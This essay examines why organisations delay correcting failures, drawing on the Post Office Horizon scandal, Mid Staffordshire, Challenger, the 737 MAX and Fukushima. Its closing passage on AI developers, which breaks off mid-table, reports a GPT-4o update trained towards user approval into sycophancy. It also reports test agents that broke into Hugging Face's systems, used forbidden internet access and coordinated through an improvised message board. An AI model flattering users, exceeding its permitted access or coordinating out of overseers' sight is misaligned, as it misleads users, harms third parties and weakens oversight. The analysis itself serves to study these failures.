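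The movement of emergency department doctors from very sick patients to less sick ones is the clearest sign that an incentive changed behaviour, since there was no medical reason for it at the time. The effect of the foundation-trust bid is harder to isolate because the trust needed to save money anyway, and the whole health service was in deficit in 2005–06.

### Warnings before the trust's promotion

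Managers and regulators had plenty of evidence that something was wrong.

| Date | Warning | Who could have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The trust's official rating fell from three stars to none | Managers, health authorities and the public |
| January 2007 | The Royal College of Surgeons called the surgical department dysfunctional | Managers |
| April 2007 | Published statistics put deaths 27 per cent above the expected number | Managers, regulators and the public |
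| 2007 | A nurse, Helene Donnelly, reported that emergency staff were falsifying waiting times | Managers |
| Late 2007 | Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital, began a campaign with other relatives | Managers, regulators and the public |

Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, nevertheless granted the hospital foundation trust status on 1 February 2008. The Healthcare Commission began investigating it the following month. Monitor mainly examined finances and management, and neither regulator had shared enough of what it knew with the other.

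The regional health authority and the Department of Health had both examined the trust before it applied, and local scrutiny committees had found no systemic failings. Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) attributes the discovery of the failings mainly to persistent complaints from patients and their families, and partly to the death statistics.

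Much of this fits Turner's theory of scattered warnings, which doesn't require anyone to have a bad motive. But the officials who examined the bid also worked for a government that wanted more foundation trusts. A refusal would have counted against that policy, while an approval would have caused trouble only if somebody later discovered how bad the care was.

### The disputed number of deaths

Newspapers reported in 2009 that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died at Stafford than expected. The range did not appear in the Healthcare Commission's final report, but it spread widely. On the day Francis published his second report, Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) stated that the failings had "resulted in up to 1200 deaths".

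The figures came from a standardised mortality ratio, which is 100 times the number of deaths divided by the number expected. Statisticians calculate the expected number from patients' recorded ages, illnesses and other characteristics. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,270 deaths when the expected number is 1,000, so its ratio is 127 and it has 270 "excess" deaths. But if its clerks failed to record many of the patients' other illnesses, the patients would appear healthier than they were and the expected number would be too low. Better records might raise it to 1,150, which would reduce the ratio to about 110 and the excess to 120 without any change in the number of deaths.

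The trust blamed its high ratio on poor records of this kind. University of Birmingham researchers commissioned by the regional health authority also criticised the method. Brian Jarman, whose team at Imperial College London had developed the ratio, defended it as a reason to investigate. Francis accepted in 2010 that the high ratio was a warning, but he thought it misleading to use it to estimate how many deaths poor care had caused.

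His position seems right, because an excess can include deaths that good care would not have prevented, and a hospital with an average ratio can still have preventable deaths. The evidence of terrible care at Stafford comes from records, staff and families, and does not depend on the statistic.

### Whether the harm at Stafford grew

Short-staffed wards could have entered the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described. Overworked nurses fall ill or leave, which gives the others more to do. Fear could also have made the problem worse. Donnelly said that colleagues threatened her after she complained, and employees who saw this would have had good reason not to report the next problem.

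Both loops are plausible, but nobody has published the monthly figures on staffing and care that would show either at work. The high death ratio published in 2007 also covered 2005–06, the year before the £10 million savings plan, so that plan cannot have caused all the trouble. The evidence fits a hospital where care was already poor, got worse when managers cut staff, and stayed bad until outsiders intervened.

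Other hospitals had the same targets, and many also cut posts in those years. The comparison with Scotland suggested that national waiting-time targets did more good than harm on average. But Stafford was not unique. In 2013 Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the English health service, reviewed 14 other trusts with high death rates, and 11 of them went into special measures. The incentives probably led to serious failures only where hospitals were badly managed.

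### Shortfalls that postmasters had to pay

Self-employed postmasters run most Post Office branches under contract. Many had put their savings into the shop and lived above it. From September 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system developed by a company that became part of Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses or gains that had never happened.

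The standard contract made postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and for any caused by their assistants. In practice the Post Office treated almost every shortfall shown on Horizon as the postmaster's debt. A postmaster who disagreed had to explain where the money had gone, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the data that could have shown a software fault.

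Suppose Horizon wrongly shows that a branch should have £2,000 more in its safe than it does. At the end of the accounting period, the postmaster cannot record a dispute on the system. She can pay the £2,000 herself or agree to repay it out of her earnings. If she can afford neither, she might declare that the cash is there so that she can open the next morning. That declaration is false accounting, a crime. If she pays, the records show an ordinary loss that the person responsible has repaid, and the fault in Horizon stays hidden.

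This arrangement gave the Post Office little reason to check its own software. Finding a fault would have cost money and cancelled a debt that it could otherwise collect by blaming the postmaster. Gary Thomas, a former member of its security team, told the inquiry that his bonus objectives had included recovering losses.

In England and Wales the Post Office could also prosecute, and it often charged people with both theft and false accounting. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, thinks defence lawyers would usually have explained that pleading guilty to false accounting might avoid immediate prison. Some people therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty whatever had happened to the money. In some cases the Post Office accepted the lesser plea only if the defendant agreed not to blame the Horizon software. Each of these convictions then looked like further evidence that the software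 was reliable.

### How past convictions discouraged a review

Postmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as the Post Office introduced Horizon. In 2003 an independent expert in a dispute over the Cleveleys branch, in Lancashire, criticised the system's reliability. The Post Office settled that claim for about £187,000 and kept the terms confidential.

The Post Office took a harder line with Lee Castleton, a Yorkshire postmaster who had asked its helpline for help dozens of times. In 2007 it won a judgment against him for about £26,000, after spending roughly £321,000 on the case. The court ordered him to pay those costs too, and he went bankrupt. Spending that much to recover £26,000 made sense only if the Post Office also wanted to deter others. One of its lawyers had recorded that the aim was to defend Horizon and send a message to other postmasters.

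By 2010 managers were explicitly linking past cases to current decisions. In August a senior manager, Rod Ismay, reviewed the complaints for the managing director and declared Horizon sound. He also gave reasons not to commission an independent review. He argued that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and that any sign it doubted its own system would halt its prosecutions and raise questions for the Court of Appeal about people already imprisoned.

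Later that year, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that publicity could harm current legal cases and help branches blame Horizon for future discrepancies. Meanwhile Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, was on trial for theft and arguing that the software was at fault. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then told colleagues he hoped the verdict would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

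These documents are unusually direct evidence of a feedback loop. Earlier convictions gave managers a reason not to look for faults. Their failure to look allowed more convictions, which strengthened that reason.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence by that autumn, but it did not disclose Clarke's advice to convicted postmasters until 2020. Largely ending new prosecutions while leaving old convictions in place is what one would expect if liability for past decisions had become the main obstacle to correcting them.

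The Post Office also protected its reputation. Martin Griffiths took his own life in 2013 after it falsely accused him of stealing £100,000. The inquiry heard that the Post Office had tried to "hush up" his case by paying his widow £140,000 in instalments and having her sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

### The arithmetic of a growing liability

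A simple model shows why an organisation with more to admit may be less willing to admit it. Suppose an organisation wrongs 50 people every year, and putting each case right costs 1 unit. Its managers can confess now and pay S, the cost of the whole backlog, or they can wait a year. If they wait, the truth will come out with probability p, and they will owe S + 50. Otherwise it will stay hidden for ever, and they will owe nothing. Managers who care only about the bill will wait whenever p × (S + 50) is less than S, or equivalently when p is below S/(S + 50).

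Illustration, with invented figures:

| Years of wrongful decisions | Cost of confessing now | Chance of exposure needed before confessing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any |
| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 67% |
| 5 | 250 | 83% |
| 10 | 500 | 91% |

After one year, the managers will confess if they think exposure is more likely than not. After ten, they will confess only if they are almost certain they will be exposed. The organisation harms 50 people a year throughout, so the number of victims grows at a constant rate while the difficulty of correction compounds.

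The feedback weakens if mounting complaints make exposure more likely, as they eventually did. A penalty for concealment can also limit the feedback. If the law doubled the bill for anything an organisation had hidden, the threshold would be S/(2 × (S + 50)), which stays below 50 per cent however large the backlog becomes.

Personal pride could produce similar behaviour without any calculation, but in Staw's experiment the extra commitment disappeared when people had inherited the failure. The Post Office's later chief executives inherited convictions they had not brought about, yet its position hardly changed. This suggests that the organisation's liability mattered as well as individual embarrassment. But some of the lawyers and investigators who advised these chief executives had worked on the earlier cases and had their own decisions to defend.

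### Exposure, convictions and redress

In 2009 postmasters formed a campaign group led by Alan Bates, and about 555 of them eventually sued. The High Court gave its first main judgment, in *Bates and Others v Post Office Ltd*, on 15 March 2019. Mr Justice Fraser held that the Post Office owed postmasters a duty of good faith and could not treat every Horizon shortfall as their debt. The Post Office then asked him to step down from the case, and he refused in *Bates and Others v Post Office Ltd (No 4)* on 9 April.

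In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* of 16 December 2019, Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. According to the Law Gazette, he wrote that the Post Office's approach to the evidence amounted to "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

The Post Office settled the case for about £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Overturning the rest one by one was slow, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of them at once.

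Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence. The figure of more than 700 often reported in the press mainly covers the Post Office's own prosecutions. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. About 236 people went to prison. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams considers a causal link a real possibility but has made no definite finding.

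By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is about 30 times the 2019 settlement. The average payment per claimant rose only from about £104,000, before legal fees, to about £124,000, so most of the increase comes from the much larger number of people paid.

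Most of the money has gone to postmasters without convictions. Of the £1,666 million paid by the end of July, £1,026 million came from the scheme for postmasters who had faced shortfalls but had neither been convicted nor taken part in the 2019 case, and £387 million came from the two schemes for convictions, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Running the schemes had cost a further £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

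The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the victims and their redress. The next five will cover how the scandal happened. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that he would publish them together and was still "some months away" from finishing. They had not appeared by the end of November, when the police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

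### Incompetence, trust in computers and weak law

Williams has already concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original Horizon system could be wrong. Marshall (2020), in *Denialism*, opens by defining denial as a person's choice, which would fit the employees who knew, while incompetence fits those who did not. Information about bugs was scattered between two organisations, and many investigators lacked the technical knowledge to question what the computer showed them.

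Incompetence explains the early years best, because a manager who heard about an unexplained shortfall at one small shop could honestly have suspected the shopkeeper. Incompetence explains Ismay's advice less well, because he identified the legal consequences of a review and treated them as a reason to avoid one.

The law also encouraged people to trust the computer. Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine was working properly. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless somebody produced evidence otherwise. The change took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Defendants now needed evidence of faults, which the Post Office and its supplier held.

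The other obvious legal weakness is that the Post Office was alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor at once. Scotland and Northern Ireland offer a partial test of how much this mattered, because public prosecutors there decided whether to bring cases. Courts there also convicted people on Horizon evidence, and continued to do so for some years after the Post Office had stopped prosecuting such cases in England and Wales. An independent prosecutor was therefore not enough to prevent wrongful convictions, at least while the Post Office supplied the evidence and vouched for it.

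These explanations partly depend on one another. A rule that makes convictions easy increases the number of past decisions an organisation has to defend, so weak law could have strengthened the feedback without giving anybody a new motive. If the Post Office had been required to prove its software reliable in the first ten cases, it might have discovered the problem when it had only ten cases to reopen.

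### Withdrawn resources and defended decisions

The Post Office is the clearer case of compounding. Managers at Stafford cut staff that patients needed, but in principle they could have reversed the decision at any time by hiring nurses, and each nurse would have cost about the same in 2008 as in 2006. If the Post Office had admitted its error in 2001, it would have had to apologise to a few people and repair some software. By 2010 it would have had to reopen hundreds of convictions, which managers cited in writing as a reason not to investigate. The Post Office therefore offers better evidence on why correction became harder, though Stafford shows more clearly how the incentive affected daily work.

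The Post Office evidence also has gaps. Ismay's review and the notes on the bug both date from 2010, a decade after the complaints began, so they cannot show how early the fear of reopening old cases began. The inquiry's later volumes may settle this. If managers were already refusing to investigate in 2001, when there were few convictions to protect, the original incentive to collect debts and defend an expensive system would be more to blame.

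Public ownership probably let both problems last longer. A private company with the Post Office's legal bills might have run out of money or attracted a buyer with no stake in its past decisions. The government is the Post Office's only shareholder (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*), and taxpayers have covered the cost, as they did for the insured American thrifts. Mid Staffordshire went into administration in April 2013, and the government dissolved the trust the following year, long after the worst care.

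Ministers can also delay the correction of failures when their own policy is at stake, as it was with foundation trusts. Ministers responsible for the Post Office long treated Horizon as an operational matter for the company. But the victims had a political remedy that customers of a private firm would rarely have. MPs pursued the postmasters' complaints for years. After more than 10 million people watched a television drama about the case in January 2024, the government introduced the law that quashed the convictions.

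Patients at Mid Staffordshire and postmasters could not easily leave. A patient who arrives at an emergency department by ambulance does not compare hospitals first. Some postmasters resigned, but giving up the contract could mean losing the shop, the home above it and the savings invested in both. Wells Fargo's customers could close their accounts, which would have cost the bank money. When people cannot leave, managers cannot learn of problems from departures and have to rely on complaints, which Mid Staffordshire and the Post Office both dismissed.

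The Post Office still had an incentive to resist claims after it admitted the scandal. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that Williams criticised the "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" of the Post Office and its advisers towards compensation offers. Hyde likewise blames the organisation's own approach, as well as its lawyers, for slow and combative claims. In the largest scheme, the Post Office was making offers to people it had wronged. Williams recommended that the government set up a permanent public body to run redress schemes for people wronged by public bodies.

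## Why some organisations correct early and others late

The Post Office took about twenty years to stop treating software errors as postmasters' debts. Boeing took eight years to correct MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Comparing these delays requires a consistent rule for when each began and ended.

### The length of each delay

In the table below, a delay starts on the earliest recorded date when someone working for or advising the organisation identified the fault or the incentive behind it. Public exposure is the first published account of the problem. Correction is the date when a change that removed the cause took effect, which can be later than its announcement.

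| Case | First internal warning | First public exposure | Effective correction | Years before exposure | Years after exposure | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | August 2004, investigator's memo on sales targets | October 2013, Los Angeles Times | October 2016, end of sales targets | 9.2 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| *Challenger* | September 1977, engineer's memo on the joint | February 1986, New York Times | September 1988, first flight with redesigned boosters | 8.4 | 2.6 | 11.0 |
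| 737 MAX | November 2012, simulator test | November 2018, notices to airlines after the first crash | November 2020, return to service with new software | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Mid Staffordshire | January 2007, surgeons' report | Late 2007, relatives' campaign | Between March 2009 and November 2014 | about 1 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 8 |
| Post Office | By September 1999, Fujitsu staff | May 2009, Computer Weekly | December 2019, High Court judgment | 9.7 | 10.6 | 20.3 |

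Some of these dates are debatable. Mid Staffordshire has no clear end date, because its chief executive and chair left in March 2009 but the trust ran the hospital until 2014. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also records a Boeing employee's question in December 2015 about relying on a single sensor. Counting from that question would cut the MAX delay to just under five years.

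The Wells Fargo delay lasted about nine years if it ended when reported misconduct began to fall, after 2013. The Post Office had also largely stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence by then. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* dates the wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015, so they ended about four years before the judgment. Whichever of these dates is used, every delay except Mid Staffordshire's still lasted about five years or more.

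At Wells Fargo, NASA and Boeing, roughly three-quarters of the delay came before the public knew about the problem, whereas at the Post Office more than half came afterwards. Publicity therefore helped, but it did not guarantee a quick correction.

### Selection on the outcome and hindsight

All five organisations are in the table because they failed badly. An organisation that corrects a fault two weeks after the first memo rarely faces an inquiry, so the table cannot show how long correction usually takes. This selection on the outcome also makes it hard to tell which features of these cases caused the failures.

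Inquiries into failures alone cannot show whether organisations that ignore warnings fail more often, because they leave out those that ignored warnings and survived. In an invented example, ten organisations out of 1,000 fail, and inquiries find that seven of the ten had ignored a serious warning. If 700 of the 1,000 had ignored one, the failure rate would be 1 per cent with or without an ignored warning. If only 300 had, the rate would be 2.3 per cent among those that ignored a warning and 0.4 per cent among the others.

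Hindsight creates a different problem, because a warning looks clearer once people know that it was right. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. On average, those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who were told that the British had won estimated that the chance beforehand had been 57 per cent.

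Managers also receive warnings that turn out to be wrong. Suppose 100 engineers each report a possible fault. Two are right, and each real fault will cost 400 if left unfixed. If every fix costs 10, fixing everything costs 1,000 and ignoring everything costs 800. Ignoring the warnings would be the better policy, although people would judge it harshly after the first disaster.

But if a check costing 1 can reveal whether a fault is real, checking all the warnings and fixing the two real faults costs only 120. Managers who did not investigate therefore have a weaker case that their critics are judging them in hindsight. The Presidential Commission found that after a 1977 test showed the booster joint opening, Thiokol scheduled no further tests to confirm or disprove the result. In May 1980 a NASA review panel recommended full-scale tests of the joint, including firings with the propellant as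 cold as 40°F. Programme staff replied that existing and planned tests were enough.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake while the reactor was at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had asked for clearer instructions, but they did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

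That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants and spend about two weeks on site. INPO grades each plant and privately shares the results with the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses poorly run companies in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when setting premiums.

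By law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute. But until 1988 the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor, so the law alone probably gave operators little reason to police one another. The larger threat was that another accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every plant.

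Peer pressure from INPO had little effect at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where control-room operators slept on duty, until a regulator closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down in March 1987. Early the next year, INPO's president told the company that its leadership was at fault. The company's chairman and president soon left, partly because of this pressure.

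American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 90 per cent in 2002, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to almost none. INPO was one of several changes in this period. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many plants later passed to larger companies that sold power at market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associated these changes in ownership and pricing with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance.

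The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence, because such accidents are so rare that a long clean record could be partly luck. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage.

INPO is a useful contrast because an entire industry changed after an accident that caused no immediate deaths. But INPO was founded after that accident, so it does not show that the industry could act on warnings alone.

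### Two plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami towards several nuclear plants. The wave was about 13 metres high at Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which shut down safely. At Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), it flooded the site to a height of around 14 or 15 metres and disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

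Tohoku and TEPCO both originally planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, but Tohoku built Onagawa 14.8 metres above sea level. *Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014) credits Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who argued for the greater height. TEPCO cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to place the reactors on firmer ground and make it cheaper to pump seawater.

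TEPCO had a chance to reconsider in 2008, when its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked a professional society to study the method and did not strengthen the plant in the meantime. TEPCO gave the estimate to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The delay of under three years was much shorter than most in the table, but still too long.

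The two companies had broadly similar incentives. Both were regional monopolies that could recover approved costs from their customers. This makes the contrast better evidence about judgement and attitudes to safety than about pay or targets, although other things differed too:

- Large tsunamis had struck the coast near Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, while Fukushima's recorded history gave less warning.
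- TEPCO planned its plant several years earlier, when engineers knew less about earthquakes.
- Onagawa kept one of its five outside power lines. The earthquake cut off all outside power at Fukushima Daiichi.

Luck also mattered. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, which left it less than a metre above the wave. The owner's attitude to safety cannot fully explain which plants avoided a meltdown, because Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, avoided one too. Daini faced a lower wave along most of its site and kept an outside power line.

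After the disaster, Japanese courts disagreed about how much the 2008 estimate should have mattered. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025. In a separate 2022 case, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that a seawall based on the estimate would probably not have prevented the flood. Waterproof doors and generators on higher ground might have worked, and they would have been cheaper and quicker to install than a seawall.

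### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Rewards and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Often lost their jobs, but could earn large awards if the government was a victim |
| Financial analysts | 14% | Little sign of a career benefit |
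| News media | 13% | Career benefits for journalists in prominent cases |
| Industry regulators | 13% | No direct financial reward |
| Auditors | 10% | More likely to lose the client |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% | No direct financial reward |
| Shareholders | 3% | Could protect their investment, but each gained only a small part of the benefit |

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and others exposed the remaining cases. Auditors and the stock market regulator, whose work includes detecting false accounts, together exposed only about one fraud in six.

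Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, although 82 per cent of those whom Dyck and his colleagues could name said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. American law lets people who report fraud against the government claim 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

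A reward could make reporting fraud financially worthwhile. For example, reporting might cost an employee $800,000 in future pay, but a reward of 15 per cent of a $20 million recovery would bring her $3 million. She would expect to gain financially if her chance of success were above about 27 per cent. Without a reward, she would lose money even if she succeeded.

The healthcare comparison is observational, and medical staff may simply find false bills easier to recognise. The study also cannot show who would have exposed the frauds that stayed hidden. But its findings fit Wells Fargo, the Post Office and Mid Staffordshire, where journalists or the people harmed made the problem public. With *Challenger* and the MAX, nobody made the problem public until after a fatal accident.

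In a limited and unfinished review, lawyers for Wells Fargo's directors found no pattern of retaliation against employees who complained. Only three of the eleven former employees the lawyers approached agreed to speak.

### Harm that comes late or falls on outsiders

Managers may delay a correction because somebody else will suffer the consequences of waiting. Suppose a coastal plant has a 1 in 500 chance of being hit by a destructive wave each year. The chance is about 8 per cent over 40 years but only 1 per cent during a manager's five years in charge, so a manager who postpones building a seawall will usually leave before any such wave arrives.

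This explanation fits Fukushima Daiichi. It also fits the Post Office and Mid Staffordshire, because postmasters and patients suffered most of the harm. Until the 2015 lawsuit, Wells Fargo did not recognise that customers could pay fees when staff secretly moved their money into new accounts.

This explanation fits *Challenger* less well. NASA was risking its own astronauts and its main programme, and every launch carried the danger. Boeing also stood to lose far more than it saved on training. At Onagawa, the benefit of building higher was just as distant as at Fukushima, but Tohoku built higher anyway. Managers can therefore delay even when much of the harm would fall on them, particularly if they do not believe the warning.

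### Bad news that passes through those it implicates

A warning often has to go through the people whose decisions caused the problem. If a message must go through four managers and each passes it on 70 per cent of the time, it reaches the top 24 per cent of the time. Managers who soften the message reduce its effect further.

NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Presidential Commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the second O-ring was not a dependable backup. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called it the "secret seal" because nobody he knew had heard of the problem. In 2012, the risk officer of Wells Fargo's retail division complained that a draft report to a board committee made an increase in suspicious activity look worse than it was. The bank's head of investigations told auditors that this was "a classic case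 of minimizing" bad news for senior executives.

However, people who were less responsible for the problem also failed to act on bad news. The auditors received the same email, which described a worrying rise in sales misconduct, but they did not follow it up, partly because one of them assumed that the investigators were doing so. NASA headquarters received a briefing on the O-rings in August 1985. The briefing described the lack of a good backup seal as "most critical" but concluded that flying was safe as long as the joints passed certain checks. Regulators approved Mid Staffordshire's promotion even though the trust's high death rate was public.

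A better reporting channel would have helped most with *Challenger*, where senior officials said they would have acted differently if they had been given the information. It would have helped less at Mid Staffordshire, where many people already had the information but nobody took responsibility for acting on it.

### Overseers who depend on the overseen

An overseer may be lenient with an organisation that supplies its information, pays its staff or carries out its policy. By November 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a later draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49 per cent doubted that it would address safety concerns.

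Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an investigation for the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. The officials who assessed Mid Staffordshire's bid for foundation status worked for a government that wanted more foundation trusts.

Dependence explains less at Wells Fargo. The bank's main regulator also supervised other large banks, and found far fewer unauthorised accounts when it later reviewed them. INPO is an even clearer exception, because the companies it inspects fund it and supply many of its inspectors. But INPO depends on the whole industry rather than on any one plant, and an accident at a badly run plant would threaten all its members. A Boeing employee who certified aircraft for the FAA, by contrast, depended on a single company, and refusing certification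 would have delayed that company's schedule.

This suggests that an overseer's independence from the industry matters less than what the overseer stands to lose by approving something unsafe. INPO is only one example, though, and it has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant.

### Liability created by admission

The Post Office's managers wrote that an independent review could halt prosecutions and reopen old convictions. TEPCO similarly admitted in October 2012 that it had feared new safety measures would encourage lawsuits and public doubts about its existing plants. After the first MAX crash, both Boeing and the FAA initially omitted MCAS from their warnings to pilots. The House committee's staff thought both were more intent on justifying earlier mistakes than on confronting the danger. The FAA said it had left MCAS out to avoid confusing pilots in an emergency.

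An organisation that has only just made a mistake has little to admit, so fear of liability cannot explain why a delay begins. In 2004 Wells Fargo could have abolished its sales targets without having to reveal millions of suspicious accounts. The explanation is also weak for *Challenger*, because a redesign in 1977 would have taken time and money but exposed NASA to few lawsuits. At Mid Staffordshire, managers could have hired more nurses without admitting to anything.

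Liability probably prolongs delays more than it starts them, which would help to explain why more of the Post Office's delay in correcting its mistake came after the press exposed it than before. INPO makes it easier to admit a problem by keeping its reports confidential, so a plant manager can tell other operators about a mistake without telling the public. But people living near the plant cannot see the reports, so they have to trust the industry to act on them.

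## Warnings and responses at AI developers

In most of the earlier cases, the failures took years to correct. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have reacted to some of their own failures within days or weeks, although staff had often seen signs of trouble beforehand. The best-documented episodes occurred at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts and journalists' interviews with unnamed staff, so it is weaker than the findings of an inquiry like the Rogers Commission, which could question witnesses in public.

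### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

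OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

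In an example with invented figures, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval.

| Weight given to user approval | Score of the frank answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours the frank answer when approval has a weight of 30 per cent but the flattering one at 40 per cent, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

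Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

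By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The record shows an incentive that acted on the model rather than on employees through their pay. User approval is a proxy for usefulness, and training rewarded the model for raising it. The launch review then relied partly on the same proxy. Testing whether people like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to seek their approval. OpenAI's account gives no sign that a deadline or a bonus influenced the decision. The mistake arose partly because the company had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

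The harm prompted a correction within days because users could see the fault in ordinary conversations and OpenAI still had the old version to go back to. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the figures looked good.

### Missed signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

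The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published that August, and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
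| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
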